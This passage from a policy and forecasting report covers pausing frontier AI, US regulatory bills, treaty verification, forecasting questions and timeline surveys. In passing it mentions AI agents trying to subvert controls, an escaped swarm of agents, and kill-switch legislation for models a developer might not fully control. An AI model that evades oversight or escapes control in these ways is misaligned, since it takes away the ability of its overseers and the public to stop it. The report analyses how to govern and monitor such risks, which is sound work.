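| Chips only | 6.8 times | No change | 6.8 times |
| Neither | No change | No change | No change |

A 61-fold increase would add about 27 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to the relationship that Cunningham and colleagues use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, released more than a year apart, differ by 16 points. The 61-fold estimate depends heavily on the pace of algorithmic progress. The increase would be 676-fold at Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold progress a year.

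The first objection to the overhang argument is that the pause does not create this compute. At the same growth rates, developers would have reached the 61-fold level after two years without a pause, and probably passed it, because the largest training runs have been growing faster than the supply of chips. The pause still delays dangerous models, but it also removes the series of weaker models that would have come first.

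The jump would also probably be smaller than the table suggests. Gundlach and colleagues found that much of past algorithmic progress depended on larger training runs, which a halt would forbid. Investors would buy fewer chips if nobody could train on them. If annual investment stayed at its 2025 level, the stock of compute would roughly triple in two years, as calculated earlier in this report. If algorithmic efficiency also grew by a factor of only 1.5 a year, the jump would be about sevenfold. A developer also could not put every new chip into one run without taking many away from paying customers.

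Regulators could also end the pause in steps. If they tripled the limit on effective compute every three months, starting from a 61-fold backlog, the limit would take about 21 months to catch up with what developers could otherwise build. It would take only about a year if chips and algorithms did not keep improving in the meantime. Over the 21 months, evaluators would have six or seven intermediate levels to study.

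A staged exit only works if everyone follows it. A violator who trained first would gain the backlog, so the temptation to break a pause grows each year that chips and algorithms keep advancing. This is the best argument for limiting chip production as well, although that would hurt hospitals, universities and others outside frontier development.

### Amodei's five principles

In September, Amodei proposed three steps: independent evaluators inside every frontier company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. He called the evaluators the key to verifying any commitment to slow down and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. He warned that some useful agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

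Amodei's November essay turned this into an outline for legislation. He wants the law to cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and the pace of the frontier as a whole. According to Mowshowitz, who agrees on both points, Amodei says federal law should mostly set minimum requirements that states can exceed, and complying with it should not be enough to free a company from liability.

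The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build the next one. Suppose a company needs two months to turn one model into a better one. With no wait, it could do this six times a year. A 75-day wait would cut that to 2.7 times, and the nine months that Lifland and colleagues suggest would cut it to 1.1. Anthropic's own 14-day wait would cut it only to 4.9.

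Progress would slow less than these numbers suggest, because people and older models would keep working during the wait. This is consistent with the delay of only about two months in Lifland's modelling. The rule would need to define a "much stronger" model, or a company could argue that each new version was a minor update.

Anthropic asked for much less in October. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes a leaked draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act then before Congress, and thought it might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Amodei's November principles go further, but lawmakers will learn more from the legislative text Anthropic supports than from an essay.

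### The bills in Congress

By 4 December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI but had passed none. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
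|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Main power | Block dangerous models, with no binding federal safety standards | Refuse approval for release | Block release, and limit the growth of capabilities or inputs |
| Status | Revised by Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff announced its introduction on 3 December | Discussion draft |
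| Republican backing | None formally | None | One representative |

The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. The original, introduced in July, had Republican sponsors and would have set national standards to avoid differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Jay Obernolte, who led the original, has not formally joined the revised version.

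The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that directly addresses pacing. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, require companies to stay within limits on the growth of capabilities or of the inputs used to build models. The centre could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The bill would cover models before companies use them internally, closing the main gap in release approval.

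The outline that the bill's sponsors published on 19 November also included civil penalties (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the bill in June 2027, those measures would begin in December 2028. Kokotajlo told Patel that AI research is slightly more likely than not to become fully automated in 2027. If he is right, the emergency power would matter much more than the rest of the bill.

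Other bills act on models that are already running. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). That ability would help after an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, provided the developer still controlled every copy of the model.

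Few of these bills have advanced. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. In the same week, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) found no timetable for votes on the Senate proposals.

The November elections improved their prospects. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Under the Senate's usual rules, Democrats would still need four Republican votes to end debate on a bill, and more to override a veto.

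The executive branch has moved faster. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the Trump administration's approach as a de facto licensing system for AI models. As of October, the administration had not published its framework, and outsiders did not know which models it covered. The MONITOR Act would in effect put this system into law. The White House's SI Force, an AI task force, has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The government therefore already has considerable influence over releases, but companies and foreign governments can't rely on rules they haven't seen.

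### How could inspectors verify an agreement?

The draft treaties would limit AI far more strictly than these bills. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects superintelligence to be catastrophic, published a draft agreement to be led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 1e24 operations, about a five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4. It would also restrict algorithmic research and require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s.

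A cluster of 16 H100s, the most the limit allows, would need about five years to perform 1e24 operations, since each chip performs roughly 4e14 useful operations a second during training. Inspectors could therefore ignore smaller clusters at little risk, at least until better algorithms made 1e24 operations enough for a dangerous model. But such a low threshold would bring thousands of universities and ordinary companies under inspection.

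To verify a pause, inspectors would have to establish how many chips exist, where they are and what they are being used for. They could check the number and location by comparing manufacturers' production records with buyers' declarations and then visiting data centres. To check how chips are used, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that they occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. An inspector could later compare the snapshots with the developer's account of the run.

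Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a forbidden run occupied 2.5% of the declared chips, and checking a chip always revealed what it was doing, a random check of 120 chips would find the run 95% of the time.

Undeclared chips are a bigger problem. An inventory of the world's 20 million H100 equivalents accurate to within 1% could miss 200,000. Running for 100 days, these could perform about 7e26 operations, more than it took to train Grok 4. A treaty with a low threshold would need a very accurate inventory, or other evidence such as satellite images and whistleblower reports.

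Current tracking falls well short of that. In December, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China through the company Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of it, according to Hashim and colleagues. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports three bills on chips, including the Chip Security Act. The version senators introduced in 2025 would require exported advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location. Records built to enforce export controls could later help verify a treaty, if China accepted them.

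### What would Washington and Beijing have to believe?

Each government would need to fear uncontrolled AI more than losing the race, and to believe that it would catch a violation in time to respond. If inspectors took three months to detect a forbidden run and the other country took two months to restart its own programme, the violator would gain five months.

Gaining five months by cheating would affect the two countries differently. If the American lead is four to eight months, China might draw level by cheating, while American cheating would leave China 9 to 13 months behind. China therefore has good reason to demand quick, intrusive inspection of American companies, which already keep their strongest models private. American officials would worry more about hidden data centres and stolen weights. A five-month head start would matter more to either country after a long pause, because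 the first to restart could use all the chips and methods that had accumulated.

The two governments have begun to talk about AI. Around a Chinese state visit in September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents and to encourage further cooperation, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could stop one country from mistaking an escaped swarm of agents for a deliberate attack, but it wouldn't verify that anyone has stopped training.

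Export controls make an agreement harder to reach. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while continuing to restrict its access to chips. The restrictions slow China down and give the United States something to offer in negotiations, but Chinese officials could see a pause on those terms as a way to make the American lead permanent. Patel reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo, despite their different AI timelines, both think the United States should stop antagonising China if it will eventually need a treaty.

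The United States could also start alone. The AI Futures Project's earlier plan, *AI 2040*, put international coordination before serious domestic rules, but Lifland and colleagues now think it may be good to start domestically. Slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to train on and less valuable algorithms to steal. The more Chinese developers depend on American work, the less of its lead the United States would give up by going first.

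## Which forecasting questions would tell the scenarios apart?

The most useful questions are about particular inputs, for example, how fast a developer's models improve once its chip supply stops growing. Forecasts of when AI will surpass human experts get more attention but are less useful, because the answer "not yet" fits almost any explanation of what is holding AI back.

A question is diagnostic if the scenarios imply different answers to it. It also has to resolve clearly, and soon enough for someone to act on the answer.

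### How much can one answer teach?

Bayes' rule shows how far an answer should change our minds. We multiply the odds between two scenarios by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the answer that came:

odds after = odds before × P(answer if A is true) / P(answer if B is true)

Suppose scenarios A and B each start at 50%, and a question has an 80% chance of resolving "yes" under A and a 20% chance under B. A "yes" would then raise A's probability to 80%. If the chances were 80% and 70%, a "yes" would raise it only to 53%, so the question would hardly be worth asking.

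Unclear wording loses much of this information. If it led the judges of the first question to the wrong answer one time in ten, the question's 80% and 20% would become 74% and 26%, and a "yes" would move the odds to less than three to one. Two "yes" answers to questions of this kind, judged without error, would together give odds of sixteen to one, but only if the answers were independent. If one shortage of memory chips explained both, the second answer would add little.

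Forecasting questions can leave two of the three scenarios tied. If the capability, compute and institutional scenarios start at a third each, and chip rents stay high, which had an 80% chance under the compute scenario and 20% under each of the others, the compute scenario rises to 67%. If companies then hold back their best models for many months, which had an 80% chance under the institutional scenario and 20% under each of the others, the compute and institutional scenarios are tied at 44% and capability is at 11%. Such a tie could mean that compute limits the speed of research while safety limits releases.

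### Writing questions that resolve

*AI safety forecasting questions*, a 2023 list that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned, includes the question of how long it will take to go from automating 15% of human labour to automating 60%. The answer would matter a great deal, but nobody publishes a measure of labour automated, and the list marks the question as possibly unresolvable. It suggests that a "resolution council" judge the answer when no data series settles it.

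Even careful wording can mislead people. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of surveys. According to comments on FRI's *Introducing LEAP*, FRI revised its announcement of the panel after readers noticed that one question had called for a prediction of how other people would judge AI progress, rather than the chance that the progress would happen.

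A current wager with much clearer terms is on whether real American GDP per person will rise at least 15% in a year, measured from its previous peak, by the end of 2033. Measuring from the peak prevents a rebound from a recession from counting as an AI boom. The economist Arnold Kling reads the odds as four to one against, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026).

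### Ten questions

The thresholds in this table are illustrative, and the last three columns give the more likely answer under each limit. ECI stands for the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Question | Answer due | Capability is the limit | Compute or energy is the limit | Institutions or safety are the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a frontier developer whose compute has stopped growing still gain 5 ECI points in a year? | End of 2028 | Either | No | Yes |
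| Does the hourly rent of an H100 chip fall by less than 20% in 2027? | January 2028 | No | Yes | No |
| Is less than half of the data-centre capacity announced for 2027 drawing power by mid-2028? | July 2028 | No | Yes, for lack of equipment or grid connections | Yes, for lack of permits or local consent |
| Do the best internal models reach the public more than six months after training ends? | End of 2027 | No | Only if they cost too much to run | Yes |
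| Does output per hour grow much faster at firms that have reorganised around AI than at similar firms with the same models? | End of 2028 | No | No | Yes |
| Do new phase II drug trials finish recruiting patients 20% faster than in 2025? | End of 2029 | Only after much better models arrive | No | Only after rules or trial methods change |
| Does algorithmic efficiency grow at least as fast as research effort? | Early 2028 | No | No | Yes |
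| Do AI agents match top researchers on open-ended AI projects that take a month? | End of 2027 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does a major government block the release of a frontier model? | End of 2027 | No | No | Yes |
| If AI matches experts at most cognitive work by 2030, does American GDP grow by more than 5% in any year up to 2033? | Early 2034 | Yes | No | No |

The threshold in the first question comes from figures earlier in the report. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. If efficiency kept tripling every year without new chips, a developer would gain about 7 points a year. If its new methods depended on larger training runs and efficiency grew only 1.5-fold a year, it would gain fewer than 3. The developer would have to be at the frontier, because one that has fallen behind can improve by copying others.

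No leading developer has stopped adding chips, so this question may never get a natural test. Choosing compute budgets at random, as Ho and Whitfill proposed, would test it experimentally.

A forecasting question about chip rents needs a baseline, because old chips normally get cheaper. If new chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, the rent of an H100 should fall by about 23% a year to stay competitive. A smaller fall would still suggest a shortage. It would not show that users were getting good value, since investors' enthusiasm can also keep rents high.

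For data centres, the reason for a delay matters as much as its length. A data centre that is idle for lack of a transformer and one that a county has refused to approve look the same in a count of missing gigawatts. The count should also record causes, as Goldman's did for cancelled and delayed projects.

A forecasting question about trial times would resolve far too late if it depended on new drugs reaching the market, because most drugs approved in 2028 will have entered trials long before current models existed. A question about how long trials take to recruit patients would cover only one part of the delay, but recruitment time can change within two or three years.

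The table omits national productivity growth because it separates the scenarios poorly before 2030. Weak models, scarce chips and slow firms would all keep it low, though a surge would be evidence against all three limits. Comparing firms that use the same model would separate the scenarios better, but it is harder to do well because better-managed firms are more likely to reorganise.

The question on government action is close to one that the Forecasting Research Institute put to its panel in 2026, on when a major government will restrict the release of a model (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). A "yes" would show that safety was the limit only if the government blocked the model because it was dangerous. A government might instead block a model because a rival country would benefit from it.

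### Growth if AI matches the experts

Forecasters answering a conditional question assume that one limit is gone, so their answers show which other limits they expect to remain. The best set of answers is in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. Respondents spent an average of eight hours on the survey.

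Respondents first gave their overall forecasts, then forecasts for worlds with slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid world, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and a task counts only if AI can do it as cheaply and reliably as a person. Assuming rapid progress therefore removes much of the compute limit as well as the capability limit. The table gives median forecasts of annual American GDP growth.

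| Group | 2045–2049, overall forecast | 2025–2029, rapid progress | 2045–2049, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The economists' extra percentage point of annual growth in the last column would make the economy of 2050 about 25% larger than in their overall forecast. That is modest for a world in which machines can do most jobs, and comparable to the boom after the Second World War. They expect slow adoption to hold back much of the gain, as it did with electricity and computers. They also mention ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres.

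Karger and colleagues found that most of the experts' disagreement about long-run outcomes was about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less of it was about how soon such AI would arrive. Asking the same people what they expect in the first two years after AI matches human experts at a particular job would therefore help more than asking them about model capabilities again, which would not settle much.

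These forecasts are limited by the survey's response rate of about 3%. The medians also don't show the wide range of possible outcomes. For example, the median economist gave a 10% chance that growth in the rapid world would exceed 7% in the late 2040s.

Health forecasts sound more ambitious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* includes a forecast of a ten-year increase in life expectancy if AI progress is rapid. That would be hard to achieve if clinical trials stayed as slow as they are now, so these forecasters seem to expect the limits on medicine to loosen.

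### What the shortest timelines assume

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, sharply shortened its forecasts. In that scenario, AI goes from automating all programming to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, defined as the point when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

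Their main evidence is METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They infer from this that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November.

They used several methods to turn that figure into a date:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
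|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how automated its research is | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in research productivity per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

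The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods depend on information about one company. METR's estimate is also uncertain. If the true acceleration were 1.3-fold, the low end of METR's range, and AI caused 80% of it, AI's effect would be only about 1.2-fold, and the case for 2027 would be much weaker.

The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows down, which removes most of the institutional limit. Lifland and colleagues think companies should pause, so they are forecasting what happens if companies don't follow their advice. If companies do slow down substantially, nobody will be able to score the forecast. Extending a recent trend also assumes that the inputs behind it, including the supply of chips, will keep growing.

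The group's earlier forecasts give some idea of how stable this one is. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they later raised this to 75%. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), made only a slight change, and the large one followed in November.

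All three revisions in 2026 brought the dates closer. A forecaster who uses evidence well should not be able to predict the direction of the next revision, so a long run in one direction would suggest a bias. But three is a short run, and three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time.

The August update also describes a problem with METR's time horizon, on which the group had based its forecasts. Nobody knows what horizon would amount to a fully automated programmer, so the group began to use the speed-up that AI gives human programmers as well. That measure is closer to what the forecast is about, but it relies on people judging their own productivity.

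### Kokotajlo, Erdil and a pilot survey

Kokotajlo gives AI a more than 50% chance of becoming more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Ege Erdil gives it about 20%. In their debate with Patel, Erdil attributed most of the gap to disagreement over how far AI can improve itself with a fixed pool of chips and roughly fixed data. Kokotajlo expects weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data to disappear quickly once AI automates research. Erdil thinks the evidence for such a feedback loop is too weak to justify high confidence.

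We would learn only a limited amount by waiting to see who is right. Suppose Kokotajlo's view gives a 50% chance that such AI arrives by the end of 2027, and Erdil's gives 10%. If we start with even odds between the two views and it has not arrived by then, the odds move only to 1.8 to one in Erdil's favour. If it has arrived, they move to five to one in Kokotajlo's favour, but by then the forecast will have lost most of its use. Watching a developer with a fixed supply of chips would test their actual disagreement, possibly before anyone had built such a system.

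Erdil predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store, and that robots will do simple chores such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. Both predictions are easy to check, but Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence that year, would presumably make them too. Their success therefore wouldn't distinguish the two views, though their failure would count strongly against Kokotajlo's.

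In a 2025 pilot survey, METR and FRI asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters about the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress. Specifically, they asked how likely it was that, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024. The experts' median answer was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

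The two groups then considered how various test results would change their forecasts. If AI outperformed people at month-long, open-ended research projects, the experts' figure would barely rise, to 20.5%, but the superforecasters' would reach 18%, removing most of the disagreement. Success on a benchmark of day-long tasks would change little, because many respondents already expected it by 2027. Both groups thought physical computing power was unlikely to expand faster, so any acceleration would have to come mostly from better methods.

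The experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of world energy use within a year, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. With 18 respondents, some of whom seem to have understood the definitions differently, the exact figures mean little. But the pattern matches the larger economic survey, in which capability was also the smaller source of disagreement.

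FRI's larger panel has mostly expected slower change. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of its forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. About half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement among the experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

The panel's forecast for data centres is more relevant to the compute limit. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 expected the world's largest sites (at least 100 megawatts) to have a combined capacity of 92 GW by the end of 2030, up from 36 GW in 2024, which is growth of about 17% a year. If chips also did 40% more work per unit of energy each year and AI's share of these sites stayed constant, the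 sites' AI computing power would grow about 1.6-fold a year, much slower than the recent yearly tripling. So the forecast implies either a tightening energy limit or a large shift of existing sites towards AI.

### How past forecasts turned out

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts were also too low.

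| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
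| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large effects yet | No large effects |

Forecasters' biggest errors were about mathematics. In 2025, LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for a result of that kind was about 2054.

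Todd attributes the errors partly to misreading benchmarks. On a steady trend, a rise from 10% to 20% is as large a step as a rise from 2% to 4%, so a forecaster who expects 12% after 10% will be far too low. It was also unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. Many of Todd's forecasts were halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued.

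Forecasters have done better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares predictions for the end of 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. The largest miss was on a cybersecurity benchmark, where the median forecast was 62% and models reached 82%. In a tournament that began in 2022, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on 38 questions that have since resolved (Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*).

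### Do errors about capability carry over to effects?

The record so far suggests that accurate forecasts of AI's economic effects need not depend on accurate forecasts of its capabilities. Most forecasters badly underestimated what models could do in mathematics, yet they were right that GDP and employment would change little by 2026. For 2025, one forecaster on the blog Planned Obsolescence expected somewhat higher benchmark scores than models achieved but much lower revenue than companies earned. Todd's median revenue forecast for 2026, $225 billion, now looks too high.

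The absence of a large effect by 2026 is only weak evidence for the cautious economists, because most people who expected explosive growth in the 2030s would have predicted it too. If the optimists gave that outcome a 90% chance and the economists gave it 98%, observing it moves even odds only to 1.09 to one in the economists' favor. Revenue and the share of work done with AI, the measures closest to actual use, both rose faster than most forecasters expected.

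An error in forecasting AI capability leads to an error in forecasting its effects only if capability was what limited those effects. Someone who expected weak models to keep drug development slow, but saw strong ones arrive early, should expect faster drug development only if better models can shorten the trials or improve their success rate. Forecasters should therefore give reasons for their forecasts of effects, so that readers can tell which ones to change after an early surprise about the models.

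### Data that only developers hold

Several of the ten questions depend on private information. Outsiders can collect chip rental prices, satellite images and trial registrations, but they can't see how good a company's unreleased models are, how long ago those models finished training, or how much research effort each improvement took.

Cunningham and colleagues list three kinds of data that developers could measure and feasibly publish: how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing; how their research spending divides between people, data, experiments and running models; and what share of their technical advances AI produced. The spending shares would roughly show which input a company finds scarcest.

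The growth of algorithmic efficiency is probably the most valuable of these. Tadepalli calculates that knowing it would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about whether a software intelligence explosion occurs in the model described earlier, while knowing all the other inputs together would resolve 24%. Published estimates also disagree most about this input. The model ignores compute bottlenecks, so measuring this growth could be more or less valuable than the calculation suggests.

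*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader set of 14 metrics, some of them about safety. It defines an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow the gap by giving researchers more time and better monitoring tools. It could widen the gap if agents produced more work than people could review, or if people lost the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes.

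No single number measures that gap, so Chan and colleagues recommend reading several metrics together. If a company lets AI make more of its high-stakes decisions while reviewers find more defects in AI's work, the safety limit is probably tightening. Other metrics include how researchers divide their time, which systems AI agents have permission to use, and how often agents try to subvert controls.

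A company can survey staff about their productivity within a week, but people judge their own productivity badly. Randomly assigning researchers to work with or without AI would give better evidence but cost much more. Outsiders can already use public sources to estimate headcounts and how compute is divided, though the ranges are wide.

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this secret, since a detailed account of efficiency gains could help a competitor. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect sensitive figures confidentially and perhaps publish totals for the whole industry. Those totals would not answer the first question in the table, which is about a single developer. An auditor with access to that developer's records could instead publish only a yes or no to a question agreed on beforehand. Forecasters could then score their predictions, and competitors would learn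 very little about the company's methods.
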